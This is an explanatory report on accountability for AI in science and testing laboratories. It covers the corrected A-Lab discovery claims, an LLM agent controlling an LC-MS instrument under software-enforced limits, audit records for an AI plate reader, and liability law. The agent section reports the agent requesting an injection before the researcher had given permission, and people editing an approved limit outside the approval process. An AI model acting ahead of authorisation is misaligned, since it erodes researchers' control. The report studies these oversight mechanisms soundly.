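| The calculated pattern fits the data very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit isn't the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are in the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The identification is correct, but the compound had already been reported | 3 |

The most common error concerns atoms that can swap places. For a compound of magnesium, titanium, nickel and oxygen, the predicted structure had the magnesium and nickel atoms in a regular arrangement. Chemists already knew a compound with the same composition in which those atoms are mixed at random. The ordered version would be new, but claiming it requires evidence that the atoms are ordered, which X-ray patterns often can't provide. Five of the other products were close relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

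Leeman and colleagues also objected to the method of proof. It isn't enough to show that a new compound could explain the pattern, because a mixture of known compounds might explain it just as well. Their own analysis was limited because they had to recover the data from published graphs, and they didn't claim their fits were definitive.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied in *Author Correction* that they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform", not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, then reanalysed the diffraction patterns of the remaining 40 reported successes by hand. They confirmed 36 and found the other four inconclusive, and reviewers assessed this new analysis. The success rate is now 36 out of 57, or 63%. The 36 confirmed compounds aren't the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues had counted.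 The correction also replaced "novel" with "inorganic" in the paper's title.

The correction gives up the claim of novelty but maintains that A-Lab made what it set out to make. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023), as corrected, explains that a partly disordered version of a target counts as a success. It also answers the complaint about poor fits by reporting that, in each of the 36 cases, the pattern fits satisfactorily only if the target is included. Because the definition of success now allows for disorder, the complaint about disorder has little bearing on the success rate, although it undermined the original headline claim. The summary above the corrected article still credits A-Lab with discovering 41 novel compounds, so evidently nobody was responsible for checking every line.

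The serious dispute was about two human decisions, not how the robots mixed and heated the powders. People chose to treat a compound as new if a particular database of known structures didn't list it, and to accept the software's identification as sufficient evidence for a claim of discovery. Both decisions belong to the fourth question, and the philosophers' responsibility gap doesn't excuse them, because a trained crystallographer could have foreseen the problem. Leeman and colleagues found much of it in the published graphs.

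All 16 authors answered for these decisions, since the correction appeared under their names. Two of them, Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder, were the corresponding authors, whom critics could contact with questions. Joint authorship doesn't show who judged the 41 patterns good enough before submission, or whether anyone had been asked to look for known compounds. The journal's peer reviewers didn't prevent the problem either.

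On the corrected figures, the software was right in at least 90% of the successes it reported. That is good enough to guide a search, where an error wastes a few hours of furnace time, but a list of discoveries needs a higher standard. *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) argues that MatterGen, Microsoft's model for designing materials, has since made the same mistake, proposing a "novel" compound that was already in its training data. A research group that uses such a model should name the person who checks each candidate against known disordered compounds.

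### An agent with limited authority

A-Lab's algorithms performed a narrow task. Researchers have since let a general language model control measurements, within limits. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on a liquid chromatography-mass spectrometry (LC-MS) instrument, which separates a mixture and identifies its components largely by their mass. To find out which oxidant would produce the most of a particular dye, the chemists prepared a plate with 28 small wells containing six oxidant systems at four concentrations each, plus four controls.

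The agent first drafted the limits of the campaign: the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the volume and number of injections, and the wells it could use. A researcher approved these limits once and separately switched on the agent's permission to act. After that, the agent could choose wells, submit measurements and interpret the results without further approval. It couldn't command the instrument directly; software checked each request against the limits, the approved methods and the state of the instrument. The researcher could stop the agent at any time.

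The agent worked for as long as 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, and in that time it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. It obtained usable data from 26 of the 28 wells and flagged the other two as possible failed sample transfers. It found that potassium permanganate worked best, and a separate analysis with the instrument maker's software gave the same result. Three chemists judged its identification of the dye sound, and the researchers then confirmed it with a sample of the pure compound. Three of the weaker oxidants were too close to rank reliably, and the chemists had prepared each condition only once.

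The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 requests to use its tools. Nine of these involved scheduling conflicts, such as a full queue, a well already waiting or an instrument in use. Two were attempts to create a campaign that already existed. The last was a request to inject a sample before the researcher had given permission. The agent responded by posting the request in the project's shared workspace for the researcher to consider.

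Only one refusal in 12 passed a decision to a person. The study is good evidence that software can keep an agent within set limits, but little evidence about whether the agent can recognise an unusual situation and ask for help. Nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign. The checks also didn't cover chemical hazards, which was reasonable for measuring samples people had already prepared but wouldn't be for an agent that mixed chemicals.

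The people, not the agent, went around the approval process. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface could not amend an approved campaign, so someone wrote the new number directly into its record. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, so the change did no harm, and Liu and colleagues report it as a weakness. Still, a limit that people can change without a new approval is weak evidence of what anyone approved. The PI should name who may amend the limits and give that person a quick way to do it, or busy people will keep editing the record.

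Because the agent measured every well, the physical campaign couldn't show how good its choices were. The researchers therefore ran 23 simulated campaigns in which the agent received stored results for the wells it selected.

| Injections allowed | Campaigns that identified the best well |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 of 6 |
| 4 | 2 of 3 |
| 8 or more | 14 of 14 |

The agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, while a random order would take 14.5 injections on average. The researchers acknowledge that random choice is a weak baseline, because a simple rule could exploit the regular layout of oxidants and concentrations. All 23 campaigns used the same plate and model, Claude Opus 5, so the perfect score in the last row may not apply to other reactions.

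In the one simulated campaign that allowed 28 injections, the agent worked through the plate in order and didn't reach the best well until its 21st injection. If that pattern holds, whoever sets the injection limit also influences which experiments the agent chooses. A PI who wants a quick answer should therefore set a tight limit, rather than leave it to the platform operator, and state in the objective that speed matters more than coverage.

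### More results than experts can review

The table of four questions is a small version of the responsibility map that King recommends. The most serious objection to such a map is that making someone responsible for checking claims doesn't give them more time to do it. Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* that laboratories can now generate candidate discoveries faster than anyone can verify them, and they cite the A-Lab correction as a warning. In July 2026 they knew of no verified case in which an AI agent had made a new discovery and confirmed it experimentally without human help. Tomašev and colleagues similarly expect that as generating ideas comes to take almost no effort, the backlog will move to experimental work. A specialist who receives 50 claims a week and has time to review ten will either approve the other 40 unread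 or keep everyone else waiting.

How strong this objection is depends on what the specialist has to review. If A-Lab ran all year at its 2023 pace, it would test about 7,600 recipes and report about 880 successes. Assuming that a careful manual analysis takes three hours and a specialist works 1,700 hours a year, reviewing every test would require about 13 specialists, and reviewing only the reported successes would require fewer than two.

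| What specialists review | Hours per year | Full-time specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Every recipe, at 3 hours each | 22,900 | 13.5 |
| Every reported success, at 3 hours each | 2,600 | 1.6 |
| Every reported success as a possible new material, at 16 hours each | 14,100 | 8.3 |

A named person can't review every experiment, but one or two people could check whether each reported success contains the right compound. Proving that a material is new takes much longer, because it requires a search for known alternatives, a chemical analysis and often a second measurement technique. One specialist could do that for about 106 compounds a year, so the PI would have to choose which ones to put forward. The other 770 or so could still be useful as unconfirmed candidates if the group labels them that way. Xu and colleagues similarly recommend keeping separate counts of attempted experiments, valid measurements,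 selected claims and confirmed findings.

The weakness of this arrangement is that nobody reviews the failures. If the software wrongly reports that a recipe didn't work, the laboratory may abandon a good material, and no critic will report the error. At A-Lab's pace there would be about 4,800 failed recipes a year. Checking a random 5% of them would take about 725 hours and would at least show whether the problem is common.

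Laboratories could also have AI review the results. It could screen out obvious errors, such as a fit that misses the largest peak, but it may make the same mistakes as the first model. The database that supplied A-Lab's targets represents every compound as perfectly ordered, so a reviewing model trained only on that database would have had no basis for flagging disorder. Tomašev and colleagues propose markets in which agents and people would bid for scarce laboratory resources. Prices might help decide which candidates to test first, but a specialist would still have to judge the results.

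The group should therefore still name people despite the objection, but the map should also include their capacity. Beside the specialist's name, the PI could write how many claims that person can review in a month and how long the queue can get before the group stops making new ones. The PI should enforce that limit, since the platform operator will usually want to keep the robots busy and the specialist may be too junior to stop them.

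## Recording decisions and tracing errors

A failed recipe at A-Lab or a "no growth" reading in a drug factory may not be questioned for years. By then, the sample is usually gone and the people involved may have left. King warns that AI scientists could "automate error" and wants them to have complete provenance, a full history of where each result came from. An ordinary testing laboratory needs that history too. Its records are good enough if an outsider can use them to reconstruct a decision without asking anyone.

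### Two records of a plate reading

The first record below is for the 9 March 2027 plate on which Irena Marek saw a colony and the AI reader detected none. The second is what a badly designed system might keep for another plate from the same day.

| Field | Complete record | Record of a click |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Plate 0309-047, filling room 2, incubated for 5 days, with the original image | Plate 0309-052 |
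| Model and settings | Reader version 3.2, threshold 0.30, checksum correct that morning | Missing |
| AI output | No growth | No growth |
| Confidence | Score of 0.12 | Missing |
| Reviewer's own finding | Growth, one pale colony near the rim, entered at 09:42 before the AI output appeared | Missing |
| Evidence consulted | The plate, its incubation record and the image, then one culture by Joan Whitlock, positive on 12 March | Missing |
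| Final decision | Growth, one colony | Approved |
| Reason for override | Culture confirmed a visible colony | None |
| Signature | Irena Marek (imarek), analyst, 12 March 2027, 14:20 UTC | User "micro2", 9 March 2027, 16:58 |
| Meaning of signature | "I examined this plate and answer for the reading" | Missing |

The second record would look the same whether an analyst examined the plate for 30 seconds and agreed with the reader's result or somebody ticked "select all" without looking at it. The times of the neighbouring approvals would help a little. If 93 plates were approved in 40 seconds, nobody examined them, but approvals 30 seconds apart wouldn't prove that anybody did.

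A finding that the analyst enters before seeing the AI output is better evidence, because the analyst can't have copied it. On most plates, though, the finding is "no growth", which a bored analyst could enter without looking, so the record can't replace seeded errors as a check on whether analysts find colonies.

### What the rules on records cover

Rules on electronic records cover people's actions fairly thoroughly. Under the European Commission's draft Annex 11, an audit trail automatically logs who changed what and when, with the old and new values, and the software asks for the reason. Users can't share an account that can change data, so a login such as "micro2" would be a violation if several analysts used it. A signature shown on screen must include the signer's full name and username, the meaning of the signature, and the date and time. Once a record is signed, the software must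 either prevent changes or show the record as unsigned if someone changes it.

The US rule on electronic records and signatures, 21 CFR Part 11, shares many of these requirements. It requires time-stamped audit trails that keep earlier entries visible, and signatures that show the signer's name, the date and time, and the signature's meaning. Unlike the European draft, it doesn't require a reason for each change.

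A practitioner's blog post, *Draft Annex 11, Section 13*, points out that Part 11 requires the date and time of a signature, while the draft would also have systems log the time zone. The post predicts "monumental implications", which seems excessive for a requirement that applies only "where applicable". But time zones could matter to the plate laboratory. If the reader's server used UTC and the laboratory's computers were an hour ahead, then without a logged time zone, Marek's finding could appear to come after the AI output even though she had entered it first.

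The drafts are weaker on recording what the AI does. The audit trail in the draft Annex 11 covers manual interactions by users, so it doesn't cover a plate reader that clears a plate by itself. PIC/S would have systems log confidence scores and the features behind each classification, but only while a company is testing the model. A laboratory could apparently follow both drafts and still record routine results without a score, version or threshold. An investigator might recover the version and threshold from the change records, but not the score.

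The plate laboratory should therefore specify these fields itself. It doesn't need to save a heat map for every plate, because the reader is deterministic. Anyone with the original image, the model file and the settings can rerun it to get the same score and produce the heat map, provided the IT lead has kept the retired versions. For a generative model, the laboratory has to save the full prompt, any documents the model retrieved and the complete output.

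Images belong in the record too. According to PIC/S's *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of chapter 4*, the proposed rules on documentation would require images, like text, to remain complete and readable throughout their lifecycle. At 5 megabytes each, 24,000 images a year take up about 120 gigabytes, which is cheap to store.

The fields also have to be searchable. It would be very slow to use scanned forms to compare sites, as the consultant writing in Pharmaceutical Online did for the deviation tool. The draft Annex 11 does not allow copies of data that nobody can search or sort.

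Under the Commission's draft, the independent reviewer would normally check the audit trail before batch release, and the Qualified Person would have access to any findings that affect the release. The draft accepts that reading every entry may not be effective. At the plate laboratory, the reviewer could search the trail for changed readings, repeat photographs of the same plate, and approvals a second apart.

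These provisions are still drafts for human medicines. For makers of veterinary medicines, binding EU rules on computerised systems and data integrity have been in force since 16 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers*.

### A lamp that fails for two months

On 1 June 2027, a lamp inside the plate reader partly fails. The images get darker, faint colonies blend into the gel, and the reader's detection of growth drops from 97% to 85% and stays there until the end of July. (A real lamp would probably fade more gradually.) The analysts catch half of the contaminated plates that the reader misses, as in the seeded test.

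| Over two months | Normal lamp | Failing lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Plates with growth | 80 | 80 |
| Reader misses | 2.4 | 12 |
| Analysts catch | 1.2 | 6 |
| Contaminated plates recorded as "no growth" | 1.2 | 6 |

Nobody notices the problem in June. The reader flags about 132 plates instead of the usual 137, which is well within normal variation. Its software brightens every image for display, so the analysts don't see that the originals are dark. They catch two wrongly cleared plates that month, and Ruth Pickering orders an investigation only at three. In July they catch four, and the data scientist reports the figure on Monday 2 August.

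Under the draft Annex 11, a company must investigate the root cause of a significant deviation and its effect on patients and products. It must then correct the problem, prevent it from recurring and verify that the measures work.

The laboratory first contains the problem. Pickering stops the reader the same day, and the analysts go back to reading plates without it. The quality unit holds every unreleased batch that relies on recent plates. The IT lead copies the images and logs, and nobody cleans, repairs or updates the reader, because that could destroy evidence of the fault.

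The laboratory then has to work out which past results are in doubt. The IT lead measures the brightness of all the saved original images and finds a sudden drop on 1 June. Since then the reader has cleared about 3,700 plates that the analysts also recorded as "no growth", and all of them need reassessment. If the laboratory had not saved the images, the last firm evidence that the reader was working would be its acceptance test in February, and about 10,000 plates would be in doubt.

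The analysts threw the plates away weeks ago, so they have to reread the images, which takes about 31 hours at 30 seconds each. They should see brightened copies without the earlier readings, starting with images from rooms where the company fills injections and images that scored just under the threshold. If they find three of the six contaminated plates and also report growth on 1% of the clean ones, or about 37, the laboratory will have 40 suspicious images, only three of which show real growth, and no plates left to culture.

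The analysts should record each of the 40 as "possible growth, confirmation impossible" beside the original reading, which stays visible. When the quality unit assesses the batches, it should treat all 40 as growth. It also has to allow for three contaminated plates that nobody has found, so a batch isn't safe just because its images passed. The unit should rely more than usual on other evidence, such as sterility tests and later plates from the same room. For batches already on sale, the company may have to inform the regulator and consider a recall.

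Rerunning the acceptance test would not show whether the lamp was the cause, because the test images date from when the lamp was good. The reader would pass with its usual 97%, which would clear only the software. A better test is to prepare 60 plates with small colonies and photograph each one under the old lamp and a new one. Suppose the reader finds the colonies on 51 plates under the old lamp, and on the same 51 plus 7 others under the new one. If the lamp made no difference, seven gains and no losses would be as unlikely as seven heads in a row.

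The failing lamp darkened the images, and this went unnoticed for two months because nobody was measuring brightness. If the company only replaces the lamp, the same thing will happen when the new one wears out. The reader should therefore photograph a grey card every morning and stop classifying plates if the image is more than 5% too dark. This would also give the laboratory one of the measures of input drift that PIC/S proposes to require. The IT lead can test the check by dimming the new lamp and seeing whether the reader stops.

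### Who knew what

The investigation also finds that the reader's log has contained a "lamp current low" warning since 3 June, among about 400 routine messages a week that nobody was assigned to read. The supplier had seen the same fault at two other customers in April and mentioned it in a maintenance newsletter.

The last column below gives the expected number of contaminated plates that would have got through if that person or organisation had acted, assuming the lamp was replaced the next morning. Six plates actually got through, compared with 1.2 in a normal two months.

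| Who | What they knew or could have known | What they could have done | Plates getting through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts (scientific reviewers) | Two wrongly cleared plates each, and no sign of dark images | Caught 75% of the reader's misses instead of 50% | 3.0 |
| Ruth Pickering (process owner) | That lamps age, and that her alarm could easily miss the first month | Included a daily brightness check in the monitoring plan | 1.3 |
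| IT lead (system owner) | The warning in the log from 3 June | Reported it that day | 1.5 |
| Quality unit | The same monthly figures and monitoring plan as Pickering | Refused to approve a plan without a brightness check | 1.3 |
| Supplier | The same fault at other customers in April | Reported it as a fault, so that the laboratory replaced the lamp in May | 1.2 |

Everyone in the table could have prevented some of the missed plates, but even a large improvement by the analysts would have left more than twice the normal number. The other four could have prevented nearly all of the extra misses.

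The lamp warning was harder to spot among the 400 messages than it seems in hindsight. Pickering has less of an excuse, because the draft Annex 22 gives deteriorating lighting as an example of something to monitor. She should explain why the plan didn't include it, and the quality unit should explain why it approved the plan.

The analysts still have to answer for their own readings. But if all three plates found by rereading were Tom Hadley's, that would be weak evidence against him. If the three analysts had read equal numbers of plates, all three would belong to the same analyst by chance one time in nine.

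### The moral crumple zone

A company in a hurry might close the investigation with "Analysts failed to detect growth on three plates. Corrective action: retraining." This is accurate about the three plates, but the next lamp would still go unmonitored.

Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*, after studying several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. In a moral crumple zone, people attribute responsibility to a human who had limited control over the system's behavior. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, while the moral version protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", whether or not anyone intended this, according to EPIC, which hosted a session on Elish's work.

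John Naughton, in a newspaper column on his blog Memex, applies the term to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner and the safety driver in an Uber test car. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a control panel light led operators to believe a valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The plate laboratory's analysts were in a similar position when the software brightened dark images before displaying them.

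Good records can make the problem worse. The plate laboratory's files contain an analyst's signature for each of 2,000 plates a month, but Pickering's signature appears only once, on the monitoring plan, and the supplier's name may not appear at all. An investigator who starts from the missed plates will find an analyst's name first. Each plate record should link to the monitoring plan and the approval for the version in use, so the other names are just as easy to find.

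The concept is useful as a warning, but it can't establish who was at fault. An investigator can call blame misplaced only after learning how much control the person had, which requires the kind of evidence in the table above. The nearest human may deserve the blame. For example, an analyst who approved 93 plates in 40 seconds without looking at them had the plates, the time and the authority to reject any verdict.

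The cases are also a selective sample. Famous accidents can show that this kind of blame occurs, but not how often it occurs in laboratories, where most errors get no press coverage. People with more control can also use the same argument. Pickering could say that she too was a victim of a bad lamp and a supplier who said nothing, even though she could have required a brightness check.

### Accountability, discipline and liability

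After an error, the company has to keep three decisions separate. Internal accountability means that everyone listed in the table explains their part, even if they did nothing wrong, and helps to correct the problem.

Discipline requires evidence that a particular person broke a rule they knew and could follow. Nobody had told the IT lead to read the log every day, so there is little basis for a penalty, but good reason to assign the task now. Someone other than the investigator should handle discipline. If Hadley expects his answers to go straight into his personnel file, he is less likely to admit that he was tired in July, which the laboratory needs to know.

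Legal liability doesn't depend on either of these. The company may owe compensation even after an investigation has cleared every employee, and a serious lapse may lead to no claim if nobody was hurt.

### What EU product liability law changes

Suppose a patient falls ill after a contaminated injection from a June batch. Drug companies in the EU have long been strictly liable for defective products, so the patient doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules for products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, which would include the June batches.

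Member states have to write the directive into national law. Only Hungary had done so by June 2026, according to *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a commentary by the law firm Jones Day. On 4 December, *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the Irish law firm Matheson, reported that Ireland had not yet published a draft.

The main change for the drug company concerns evidence. A patient with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, with protection for trade secrets, and the court will presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if scientific complexity makes it excessively hard to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions, but it needs good records to do so.

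Matheson advises companies to review how long they keep evidence. Claims can generally arise up to ten years after a product goes on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. European GMP rules require companies to keep batch documents for at least five years after certification. A company that deleted its images after five years might have no evidence to answer a later claim.

The directive also treats software as a product, so the reader's supplier could face a claim too, but the patient would have a difficult case. Because the reader isn't a component of the medicine, the patient would have to argue that the reader was itself a defective product and that its failure caused the illness, even though an analyst and the quality unit came in between.

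The supplier could reply that the lamp wore out after the sale. A manufacturer is normally not liable if the defect probably arose after that point, but the European Union has removed this defence when the defect comes from software or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. The patient's lawyer might therefore argue that the real defect was the missing brightness check, which the supplier could have added in version 3.2.

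If the supplier were liable, it couldn't reduce the patient's compensation by arguing that an analyst also missed the colony, because another party's omission doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. The drug company couldn't reduce its own liability by blaming the supplier either.

The new rules may not apply to the reader, since the laboratory was using version 3.1 before February 2027. If the supplier first sold that reader before 9 December 2026, the old directive applies, although Jones Day thinks a later substantial modification or update may bring a product under the new one.

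The directive covers diagnostic software but, as Matheson notes, not services in general. A patient harmed by a clinical laboratory's false result could claim against the software's manufacturer under the directive, but would usually have to rely on national law for a claim against the laboratory. However, a laboratory that trains a model for its own use may count as the manufacturer. So may one that substantially modifies a supplier's model outside the supplier's control, for instance by retraining it, and then puts it into service. Changing a threshold within the range the supplier intended probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification.

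The EU had also planned a separate directive on AI liability, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*), so national law still governs most other claims. In the UK, the Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products, but its final report is not expected until late 2027 (The Legal 500, 2026, *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”*).

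### What a supplier contract can shift

The drug company cannot claim compensation for its own losses under the directive, because only natural persons can be injured parties and the rules exclude property used solely for professional purposes. If the company spends £600,000 recalling two batches, its right to recover any of that from the supplier depends mainly on their contract and on national law.

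A contract can divide costs between the two companies, but it can't limit the injured patient's rights under the directive. It also can't make the supplier answer to inspectors in the company's place. The FDA told Purolea's owner much the same about her contractors.

The contract terms listed in the draft Annex 11 don't include compensation, so the company has to negotiate that separately. Suppose the supplier's standard terms cap its liability at one year's fee of £40,000. The company would then bear at least £560,000 of the recall's cost. It might accept that cap for faults that nobody could have known about, but ask for a much higher one if the supplier fails to report a known fault, because the supplier can avoid that loss by emailing the company.

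The contract should also define a "serious fault". The plate laboratory's supplier had agreed to report serious faults within two working days, but could say that an ageing lamp was routine maintenance. A better definition would cover anything that could reduce detection, whatever part of the reader it affects.

A supplier can keep a promise to pay only up to the value of its assets and insurance. Matheson warns that the wider definition of a product may leave gaps between product liability and cyber insurance, so the company should ask to see what the supplier's policies cover.

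The supplier may also propose a clause requiring the customer's qualified staff to independently verify every output. In a dispute, the supplier could use this clause to argue that the plate laboratory's analysts should have caught all 12 of the reader's misses, although the laboratory's own tests suggest that they catch about half. Pickering should agree to have her analysts examine every plate, as they already do, but not to guarantee that they will find every error.
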